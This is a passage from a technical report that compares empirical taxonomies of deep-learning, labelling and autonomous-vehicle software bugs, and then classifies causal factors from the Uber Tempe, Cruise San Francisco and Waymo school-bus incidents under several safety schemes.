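The first part covers failures on disturbed or abnormal inputs, and the second failures on new but ordinary ones. A team could then see which part exceeds its share and decide, for example, whether to train on degraded images or collect more ordinary ones. Pai leaves measuring the first part to future work.

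Deliberate attacks are hard to include in this calculation. A sticker on a "No Entry" sign might cause a miss in all 12 images, but nobody can estimate in how many taxi operations the sign will have one. Pavlitska and colleagues avoided this problem in their security assessment by rating how feasible an attack is, and they rated an adversarial sticker on a vehicle as medium. That rating helps a company rank threats, but it isn't a probability that an engineer can use in a fault tree.

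## Taxonomies built from recorded software bugs and labelling errors

The schemes discussed so far come from principles, published research or engineers' judgement about what could go wrong. Several groups of software researchers instead built their categories from faults that developers had already encountered. They found these faults by reading bug reports and code fixes, or by interviewing people who deal with them. Many of the faults lie outside the neural network.

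### Faults in building and training networks

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) looked for faults that occur only in deep learning. They searched 564 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three popular frameworks for building neural networks. They also used questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow.

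They first inspected a random sample of 100 fixes and bug discussions from the GitHub projects, and 97 of them involved ordinary programming mistakes unrelated to the deep learning framework. They therefore kept only items containing at least one of 105 deep learning terms, such as "layer" or "train". They then labelled 1,059 items from the two sites, of which 149 described a fault specific to deep learning.

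At least two of the researchers labelled each item. They had no fixed list of categories, so they wrote a new label or reused a colleague's. They stopped when a further round of items produced no new broad category. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners then added 226 faults, for a total of 375. The final taxonomy has 92 specific types in five top-level categories.

| Category | Typical faults | Main source |
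|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong type of network, too many layers, unsuitable activation function | Interviews |
| Tensors and inputs | Data in the wrong shape, type or format | GitHub and Stack Overflow |
| Training | Scarce or mislabelled data, missing preprocessing, badly chosen learning rate or loss function | Interviews |
| GPU usage | Mistakes in using graphics processors | GitHub and Stack Overflow |
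| API | Wrong calls to the framework's functions | GitHub and Stack Overflow only |

The faults found in the online records differed widely from those described in the interviews. The most common fault online was a tensor (an array of numbers) of the wrong shape, with 21 cases against 5 in the interviews. Interviewees mentioned a lack of training data 14 times, but it never appeared online. Wrong labels came up 12 times in interviews and once online. A likely reason is that a tensor of the wrong shape often produces an error message, which a programmer can post with a few lines of code, while a gap in the training data produces no message.

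Humbatova and colleagues then surveyed 21 other developers. Of the 15 kinds of fault in the questionnaire, 13 were familiar to at least half of them. The most familiar was problems with training data, which 95% had encountered. Of those developers, 61% called the problems critical and 78% said they took a lot of effort to fix. Wrong tensor shapes, the most common fault in the online records, were familiar to 67%, of whom 21% called them critical and none said they took a lot of effort to fix.

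Researchers still use the 92 types. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) used them as its reference list when analysing collections of faulty networks used to test debugging tools. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) used them to sort faults selected from one such collection, defect4ML. Of the 25 faults it counted, seven were poor training settings, five were wrong activation functions, and none concerned the quality of the training data. Good results on these faults are weak evidence that a debugging tool can find the faults developers consider most serious.

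### Errors in labelling

Public bug reports contain little about labels, so Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts who work with them for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. The experts came from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, including a carmaker, its suppliers and a data-labelling firm. Two researchers coded about 1,050 passages from more than 50 hours of interviews.

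The team started with 64 codes. It merged overlapping codes and removed any that came up three times or fewer, which left 18 types of error under three dimensions of data quality.

| Dimension | Error types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; missing feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; missing edge cases; selection bias; unsynchronised or uncalibrated sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; faulty bounding boxes; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; errors driven by bias |
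| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators who do not know the purpose; poor hand-offs between organisations; limited review and logging; lack of common standards; misalignment between sensors |

Many labelling errors began before annotation started, in the instructions and requirements. One expert described instructions 140 pages long. One team used a list of object classes from the United States that left out trams. Carmakers may also pass their requirements through several suppliers, so annotators receive an incomplete version and do not know what the labels are for.

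Such an error could become dangerous if annotators draw bounding boxes too small. One expert warned against this because underestimating an object's size causes problems for collision avoidance. If the same annotators also draw the boxes too small in the test set, the network's measured error will not reveal the problem.

The 18 types mix labelling errors, such as a wrong class, with their causes, such as the lack of a feedback loop in a company's process. "Insufficient guidance" comes under accuracy and "ambiguous instructions" under consistency, although the same vague sentence in a manual could count as either. Saeeda and colleagues say they placed each problem by its main effect, but an auditor might not know which effect was greater.

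Four practitioners reviewed the taxonomy and found it useful for checking suppliers and training new staff. One compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers already use. The reviewers also asked for ratings of severity and probability, which interviews could not provide. Saeeda and colleagues counted how often experts mentioned an error, so their counts do not measure how many labels in a dataset were wrong. Their rule for removing rare codes also favours familiar problems over unusual ones that might be more dangerous.

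### Bugs in two driving systems

A network in a car depends on a lot of other software. Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined two open-source systems that can drive a car without human supervision in limited conditions: Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, from an industry foundation. They collected accepted code changes up to mid-2019 whose title or tags contained words such as "fix" or "bug". Two researchers examined each change separately, using an existing list of root causes and adding to it as needed, then met to settle their differences.

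"A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs" classifies 499 bugs, 243 in Apollo and 256 in Autoware, by 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 components. The table gives the six most common root causes, symptoms and components as three separate lists, so entries in the same row are unrelated.

| Root cause | Bugs | Symptom | Bugs | Component | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm | 139 | Software does not build or install | 81 | Planning | 135 |
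| Incorrect configuration | 136 | Logic error | 57 | Perception | 83 |
| Incorrect documentation | 49 | Crash of the software | 53 | Documentation and others | 67 |
| Incorrect assignment of a variable | 47 | Documentation error | 49 | Localization | 57 |
| Incorrect condition | 30 | Wrong speed | 42 | Utilities and tools | 53 |
| Incorrect calculation | 29 | Display error | 39 | Sensor calibration | 22 |

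The counts include some duplicates, since a bug with two symptoms could appear twice. Without them, Autoware has 211 bugs instead of 256.

None of the 13 root causes concerns training. The category called "data" covers faulty data structures in the code, not unrepresentative images. Even in object detection, the component most likely to contain a neural network, 28 of the 55 bugs stopped the software from building or made it crash. The 2022 survey covers only the learned component, and its three error types do not apply to a program that produces no prediction.

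Of the 499 bugs, 140 directly affected driving, and 90 of those were in planning. Garcia and colleagues argue that research on testing had concentrated too much on object detection. One planning bug was in the check for whether the car is below the speed limit for a U-turn. The car could make such a mistake even if it detected every surrounding object correctly.

### Whether the older distributions still hold

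The main later test, by Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), shares an author with the original. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* analysed 1,331 bug fixes made to Apollo and Autoware up to November 2023. It kept the earlier root causes and added two, for typos and for problems with external software packages. It also sorted the fixes into 27 patterns by how they changed the system's behaviour.

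Improvements to path planning were the most common pattern, at 22.9%, followed by corrections to the flow of data between functions, at 13.6%. Changes to how the system interprets sensor data made up 2.3%. Over half of the corrections followed patterns that could occur in any software. The earlier study also found that planning needs the most repairs and that much of the repair work has little to do with driving.

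The figures for each project are much less stable. The table compares the share of bugs in the 2020 study with the share of correction patterns in the 2025 study. For the 2025 study, the second row combines configuration, build and dependency patterns.

| | Apollo, 2020 study | Apollo, 2025 study | Autoware, 2020 study | Autoware, 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 38% | 9% | 16% | 27% |
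| Configuration and build | 14% | 21% | 40% | 16% |
| Documentation | 15% | 8% | 5% | 4% |

Planning went from Apollo's largest problem to a modest one, while it became a larger problem in Autoware. Time alone cannot explain this, because the later sample also covers the years before 2019. The more likely reason is that the two studies counted different things. Chen and colleagues included only fixes confined to one file and recorded the type of repair, whereas the 2020 figures for planning refer to the component. In the earlier study, repairs to algorithms changed 104 lines on average, so many may have involved several files. Autoware also supplies three quarters of the later sample, so the combined percentages mostly describe Autoware.

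A study of a wider range of machines found a broadly similar pattern. *An Empirical Characterization of Software Bugs in Open-Source Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zampetti, Kapur and colleagues, 2022) extended the list of root causes from Garcia and colleagues (2020) to 14 projects for drones, cars, robots and small electronic boards. It sorted 655 bugs into 22 root causes. Mistakes in the program's logic accounted for 59% of the bugs, compared with 57% for the corresponding causes in the 2020 study. Configuration accounted for 13%, compared with 27% in the driving systems studied in 2020.

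Zampetti and colleagues added categories for hardware and for communication between devices, which together made up 8% of the bugs. They report that 33.4% of the bugs were specific to cyber-physical systems, but their counts, 194 out of 655, come to 29.6%.

One of these bugs was in ArduPilot, a program that flies drones. The barometer's altitude reading became "not a number", a value computers use for an undefined result. The software that estimates the drone's position did not check whether the barometer was healthy and probably kept using its readings. Engineers could prevent this with an ordinary check.

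Other studies use categories too different for a direct comparison of percentages:

- In openpilot, a driver assistance program, an analysis of 235 bugs gave neural network bugs a category of their own. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), the largest group, at 31%, concerned the interface with particular car models, and planning and control came second at 26%.
- For drones, *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes a study of 569 problems in ArduPilot and a similar program, PX4. That study found eight categories specific to drones, including wrong limits on parameters and mismatches between hardware and software.
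- Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework that passes messages between separate programs. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) found that 19% of bugs in such interactions arose because developers had connected the programs incorrectly.

Connections between programs also make bugs harder to trace. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on diagnosing heavy-vehicle software, cites a study of 221 bugs in seven ROS systems. The failures often involved several communicating components, even when developers could fix the fault in one file. An engineer who sees a failure in the planner may therefore need to look for its cause in another component.

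### From one wrong variable to a possible collision

Chen and colleagues describe a small bug that shows how far a fault can be from the prediction it affects. The program receives signals from the car's perception system and from an external source.

1. When a new message arrives, the program compares its time with that of the last perception message. If the gap is too long, the perception signals are out of date and the program should delete them. A developer named the wrong variable, so the program deleted the external signals instead. This is the root cause.
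2. The fault has no effect until a perception message arrives late.
3. The outdated perception signals then remain in use. The program keeps running, so nobody sees a crash or an error message.
4. Suppose the signals give the colour of a traffic light. The light has changed to red, but the planner still receives "green" and may send the car into the junction. Whether anyone is hurt depends on the crossing traffic and on any other checks in the car.

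Chen and colleagues classed the repair, which replaced one variable name, as an improvement in "environmental adaptability" because it let the system cope with delayed data. Another engineer might class the bug as a simple coding slip.

The bug does not fit any of the three error types in the 2022 survey. The detector was right when it reported a green light, so there was no generalization or distributional error, and nobody had altered the picture. The older schemes classify the bug more easily. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, it is an internal software fault from the development phase, which a late message activates. Under the automotive standards, it is a malfunction, which ISO 26262 covers.

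An investigator could still misclassify the fault as a detector error, because the records would show a red light on the video and "green" in the planner's input. The company might then retrain the detector on more pictures of traffic lights, which would leave the fault in place. To find the fault, which was in one line of a safeguard against old data, someone would have to compare the times of the messages as well as their content. A monitor that scores each prediction would not help, because the prediction was correct when the detector made it.

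### Agreement between coders

Sorting bugs by hand requires judgement, so the counts are only as reliable as the labels. The studies checked this in different ways.

| Study | Material | Who labelled it | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humbatova and colleagues | 1,059 online items | At least two researchers per item | 111 items needed a group discussion |
| Garcia and colleagues | 499 bugs | Two researchers per code change | None |
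| Zampetti and colleagues | 655 bugs | One annotator and a reviewer, then a new annotator for the whole set | κ = 0.84 and 0.66 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,331 corrections | Two researchers who also contribute to both projects | κ above 0.8 |
| Saeeda and colleagues | About 1,050 interview passages | Two researchers | κ = 0.8 |

The symbol κ stands for Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

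$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Zampetti and colleagues' coders chose the same broad category for 76% of bugs. Their κ of 0.66 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 29%:

$$\frac{0.76 - 0.29}{1 - 0.29} \approx 0.66$$

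The raters agreed on 93% of bugs (κ = 0.84) when they only had to decide whether a bug was peculiar to cyber-physical systems. But they disagreed about the broad category of almost one bug in four, even with only eight categories to choose from, so small differences between categories in such a study mean little.

Saeeda and colleagues equate their κ of 0.8 with 80% agreement, but the two figures can be equal only if chance agreement is zero. If 80% is the raw agreement, κ must be lower.

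In the interviews by Humbatova and colleagues, two evaluators marked passages that described faults. Of the 297 passages, they gave conflicting labels to only six, but only one evaluator marked 196 of them. The evaluators apparently agreed well on what to call a fault once both had noticed it, but much less on whether there was a fault to record. A statistic that covers only the choice of category would not measure disagreement about whether a fault is present.

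### Bug counts and risk

A project's bug list depends on what people notice and choose to report. *DriveFuzz* (2022) tested Autoware by generating difficult driving scenes in a simulator and found 17 unreported bugs, eight of which the developers had confirmed at the time. Garcia and colleagues note that Apollo's many driving bugs may mean only that its developers look harder for them. Faults in a trained network may be especially under-reported. A team that improves a detector with more night pictures may call the result a new version rather than a bug fix, so a search for words like "fix" would miss it.

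Open-source projects also differ from commercial fleets. Garcia and colleagues defend their choice of Apollo and Autoware by noting that companies use them. But many of Autoware's build errors appeared on computers its developers did not control, after changes in ROS and other outside software. A fleet operator with one type of vehicle and a fixed set of software would probably have fewer of these errors and find most of them before a car left the depot. Outsiders cannot check this because fleet operators generally keep their bug records private.

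The number of bugs in a category also does not measure its danger. Build errors are the most common symptom in the 2020 study, but software that does not build cannot control a car. Only five of the 499 bugs (1%) had reports that explicitly mentioned safety or security, though Garcia and colleagues think that many of the 140 driving bugs (28%) were probably safety-critical too. Reports of software crashes rarely stated whether the car would stop, stall or keep accelerating. The share of dangerous bugs could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 28% or more.

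A bug list also cannot supply the probabilities that a fault tree needs. The list records the traffic-light fault once, however often messages arrive late and however many cars run the code. Engineers would have to measure how often messages arrive late and estimate how often the light changes during the delay. The taxonomies are more useful earlier, when a team decides which failures to put in the tree. A team that relied only on the three types of prediction error would probably leave out late messages, wrong settings and failed sensor checks.

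## Three automated-driving failures sorted by each taxonomy

Bug lists record faults that developers noticed, most of which never hurt anyone. Accident investigators start from the harm and work back to its causes, so their files are a harder test of a taxonomy. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck and then dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Starting in 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses.

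### Tempe, March 2018

The Uber vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system added by the company's Advanced Technologies Group, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, and tracked her until the car hit her. The system reported no sensor or system failure.

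| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
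| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | One-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and gradual slowing |

From 1.5 seconds onwards, the car slowed slightly for a planned right turn, not because of the woman.

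The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of objects in its class and the positions already recorded for that object. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions. At 4.2 seconds, the class changed from "other" to "vehicle", so the software had no history and treated the woman as stationary. At 3.9 seconds, it had a short history and the usual goal of a vehicle, which is to follow its lane, so it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The next change of class erased that history too. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software always treated them as stationary. A straight line through all her recorded positions would probably have shown that she was heading into the car's lane.

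The software also did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have used the woman's speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber knew that people cross outside crosswalks. Its operator training covered such pedestrians, operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, and its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. In the terms of ISO 21448, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk was a known hazardous scenario.

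### The emergency response and the disabled brakes

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second so that the software had time to check whether the hazard was real, or the operator had time to take over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

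The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Even with full permitted braking from the first instant, it would have needed about

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. A rough calculation, which ignores any lag in the brakes, suggests that braking at once within both limits would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast, which would have lowered it to about 22 mph. Slower travel would also have given the woman slightly more time to leave the lane. The delay therefore probably made the crash worse, but by then the software had already lost more than four seconds to wrong predictions.

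The car had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. These figures are a best case because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tested a real car of the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber resolved both conflicts by changing its radar frequency and agreeing rules for braking priority with Volvo.

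Uber also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to stop delaying braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The developers knew this case when they revised the software, so the result is weaker evidence of how the software would handle other people with bicycles.

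### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last downward glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

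The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also described "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Uber had made complacency more dangerous in autumn 2017 by reducing the crew of each test car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the camera recordings, but in the few reviews they did in the months before and after this change, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber's driving group had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed its poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

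### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise (2024) released two reviews of the San Francisco crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical analysis, which Cruise published with redactions. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both. The Cruise car had nobody on board. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

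| Seconds from the robotaxi's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −4.8 | The robotaxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of contact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to send braking and steering commands |
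| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The robotaxi had classified and tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. Its software predicted where she and the Nissan would go and checked whether either would cross the robotaxi's path, but it did not check whether they might hit each other. After the collision, it classified her only intermittently. The robotaxi finally braked because it detected something in the road ahead, a fallback that does not require classifying the object correctly.

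Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculated that braking would have prevented it if commanded at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when the pedestrian landed in the lane. A system that reacted only to her being in the lane would therefore have had to respond instantly. Exponent also concludes that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own figure, because a braking command at the time of that collision would have come about two seconds before the deadline. Exponent argues that a human driver would probably not have stopped in time, since people typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman objects that the analysis compares the car sometimes with a highly capable robot and sometimes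 with a human driver. His case for earlier braking is stronger, because the car's cameras recorded the Nissan's collision as it happened.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

Exponent traces the dragging to a wrong conclusion about where on the car the impact had occurred. It developed in five steps:

1. The woman lay so close to the front of the car that most of her body was hidden from its lidar sensors. Only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, remained in view.
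2. When the car registered a collision, the software looked up the last tracked position of the object it had hit. That position was wrong, and the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
3. The rules ranked this side impact as less severe. They prescribed a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop on the spot.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the location as a stopping place.
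5. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

Cruise designed the pullover to bring a car to a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic. Koopman points out that the term comes from an industry document that excludes safety from its scope, and that such a stop need not minimise risk. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a stationary car in a live lane may be hit from behind, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car. An unnecessary pullover can kill, which is far worse than the blocked traffic that mostly results from an unnecessary emergency stop. A design that took this into account would have kept the car still until the software or a person had ruled out a trapped pedestrian. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving and did not need their approval.

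A monitor designed for a different problem stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, one wheel spun, and the software entered a degraded state meant for vehicle malfunctions. According to the Quinn Emanuel review, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Cruise's first account to the press said that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, because its communications staff drafted the statement before they knew about the dragging. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew, but those who briefed regulators did not point it out and relied instead on a video, which poor internet connections interrupted. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. Anyone who classified the crash from the press account would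 have recorded only the first impact and missed every factor in the five steps above.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

US drivers must generally stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car slowed for such a bus and then drove past it, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. NHTSA noted that the car had passed the bus's extended stop arm while students were on the other side of the bus. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

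The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 incidents since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses* (2025). The count had reached 20 by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). In one case, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology.

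Waymo's remedy was a software update, which all the affected vehicles had by 17 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo notified the regulator of a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, so NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* documents a remedy that was already in place. The report covers software releases from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. It states that no collisions occurred and that the sensors for avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses, but it leaves the field for the cause blank.

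The violations continued. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports that the district counted five in November and another on 1 December. Some of the November incidents may have happened before every car had the update, but the December one happened after. The NTSB opened its own investigation into the earlier incidents in Austin and one on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update was complete. As of early September 2026, it had not determined a probable cause.

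These incidents look rare when averaged over all driving. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have covered roughly 29 million miles between 20 August and 1 December. Twenty violations would be one per 1.5 million miles or so, even though all 20 come from a single school district. It would be more useful to divide by the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus, which could show whether the cars failed at one bus in ten or one in a thousand.

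Without a published cause, the behaviour could belong in several categories:

- The cars may have failed to recognise the flashing lights or the stop arm, at least from some angles. This would be a prediction error.
- They may have recognised the bus but followed an incomplete rule about when to continue. The Atlanta car's initial slowing fits this explanation, although it might have slowed for the bus simply as an obstacle.
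- The release of 20 August may have introduced an ordinary programming fault. The recall's starting date fits this explanation, but Waymo may have had other reasons for choosing it.

Each explanation would call for a different repair. New training images would help with the first but would not correct an incomplete rule.

### Fifteen causal factors

The table sorts 15 factors from the three cases by the 2022 survey's error types and safety strategies, the two ISO 21448 classes (specification gaps and performance limits), and the four categories in the Bosch list of safety concerns.

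The sorting is original to this report, and no second coder has checked it. "Nowhere" means that no category in the column fits, and "twice" means that two do. "Unknown" means that the classification depends on unpublished facts.

| Causal factor | Error type | Safety strategy | ISO 21448 class | Safety-concern category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tempe** | | | | |
| 1. The woman's class kept changing | Twice: generalization, distributional | Twice: performance and robustness, run-time error detection | Performance | Twice: open-world context, network characteristics |
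| 2. Each change erased her earlier positions | Nowhere | Inherently safe design | Specification | Analysis and evaluation |
| 3. No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Nowhere | Inherently safe design | Specification | Twice: open-world context, analysis and evaluation |
| 4. One-second delay, and no hard braking just to soften a crash | Nowhere | Run-time error detection | Specification | Analysis and evaluation |
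| 5. Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Nowhere | Nowhere | Twice: specification, performance | Nowhere |
| 6. Operator looking at a phone | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| 7. One operator instead of two, with little oversight | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| **San Francisco** | | | | |
| 8. No allowance for a collision between two other road users | Nowhere | Inherently safe design | Specification | Twice: open-world context, analysis and evaluation |
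| 9. Intermittent classification and tracking after the Nissan's impact | Twice: generalization, distributional | Twice: performance and robustness, run-time error detection | Performance | Twice: open-world context, analysis and evaluation |
| 10. Most of the woman's body hidden from the lidar | Nowhere | Nowhere | Performance | Nowhere |
| 11. Frontal impact recorded as a side impact | Unknown | Run-time error detection | Twice: specification, performance | Unknown |
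| 12. Pullover permitted with a person under the car | Nowhere | Run-time error detection | Specification | Analysis and evaluation |
| 13. Wrong label for the lane edge in the map | Nowhere | Nowhere | Twice: performance, or a malfunction under ISO 26262 | Data preparation |
| **School buses** | | | | |
| 14. Cars drove past stopped buses | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 15. The update did not end the violations | Nowhere | Inherently safe design | Nowhere | Analysis and evaluation |

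Factors 2, 3, 8 and 15 come under inherently safe design because that strategy includes specification and testing, which could have revealed them. Factor 13 matches the Bosch concern about labelling quality only loosely, because the label was on a map rather than a training image. Factor 5 combines a technical limit, the interference between radars, with a gap in the specification, the lack of a priority rule for the brakes.

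### Where the factors fit

Eleven of the 15 factors have no error type. Only factors 1 and 9 clearly involve a wrong prediction by a component that was probably learned, and each fits two types, generalization error and distributional error. To choose between them for factor 1, an investigator would need to know how often Uber's training data showed people pushing bicycles at night, which is not in the NTSB report. For factor 9, the investigator would need to know whether Cruise's data included people tumbling over a car or lying in the road. Such images are presumably rare, so distributional error is the better guess if these scenes occurred more often in use than in training, but a single event cannot establish how often they occurred in use.

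No factor involves adversarial error, because nobody altered the input to any of these cars.

ISO 21448 covers 11 factors, although the map label in factor 13 may belong to ISO 26262. It applies to hand-written rules, learned components and sensors. But its two classes are too broad to help engineers much with a repair. Erased positions, a missing goal for pedestrians and a dangerous pullover are all gaps in the specification, but fixing them required work on tracking, prediction and collision response, respectively.

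Factors 6 and 7 fit none of the categories, which is a problem because they include the NTSB's probable cause of the Tempe crash and much of what it listed as contributing. ISO 21448 considers foreseeable misuse, which would cover an inattentive operator, but misuse is not one of its two classes of insufficiency. Both factors would fit under procedural safeguards, the strategy in Varshney's scheme that the survey's table omits.

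The 2004 fault classes of Avižienis and colleagues also cover more of the list. The operator's distraction is a non-malicious human-made fault from the use phase. Switching off Volvo's braking system and adding the one-second delay are deliberate but non-malicious development faults. Volvo's system would have provided fault tolerance. However, the classes are so general that they barely distinguish the erased positions from the wrong map label, since both are internal development faults.

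Garcia and colleagues' software bug categories describe the Tempe program more specifically. Erasing an object's positions would probably count as an incorrect algorithm. But they identified bugs by starting from repairs that developers had labelled as fixes, and Uber intended the software to work this way until the crash.

Two of the three factors listed only under run-time error detection are protective measures that added to the harm. Uber's delay was a check on whether a detected hazard was real, and Cruise's pullover was a fail-safe plan. The survey lists strategies for preventing harm and has no separate entry for a safeguard that causes it. Recording these factors simply as a lack of run-time error detection would therefore be misleading, since both cars had such a mechanism and it worked as specified.

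### Comparison with published codings

Koopman classifies the San Francisco crash as a functional insufficiency because Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Factors 8 to 12 in the table fit this classification, but the map label is a less certain fit. Although Exponent does not count it as a software fault, an incorrect map entry is closer to a defect than to a performance limit, and someone could correct it without a redesign.

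Koopman's analysis also includes factors that the table omits. The robotaxi accelerated while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that the acceleration broke a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk. He also criticises the lack of any remote check before the car moved again. Under ISO 21448, both would be gaps in the specification.

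Exponent sorted causes by their contribution to each outcome instead of by type. For the dragging, it named the false side impact as the root cause and the wrong map label as a contributing factor. It concluded that the intermittent classification had not contributed to the dragging, because the collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The wrong tracked position did contribute. Factor 9 combines these two errors. Separating them puts much more emphasis on the position error, because even if Cruise had trained its classifier to recognise a person lying in the road, the car would still have pulled over if it had placed the pedestrian at its side.

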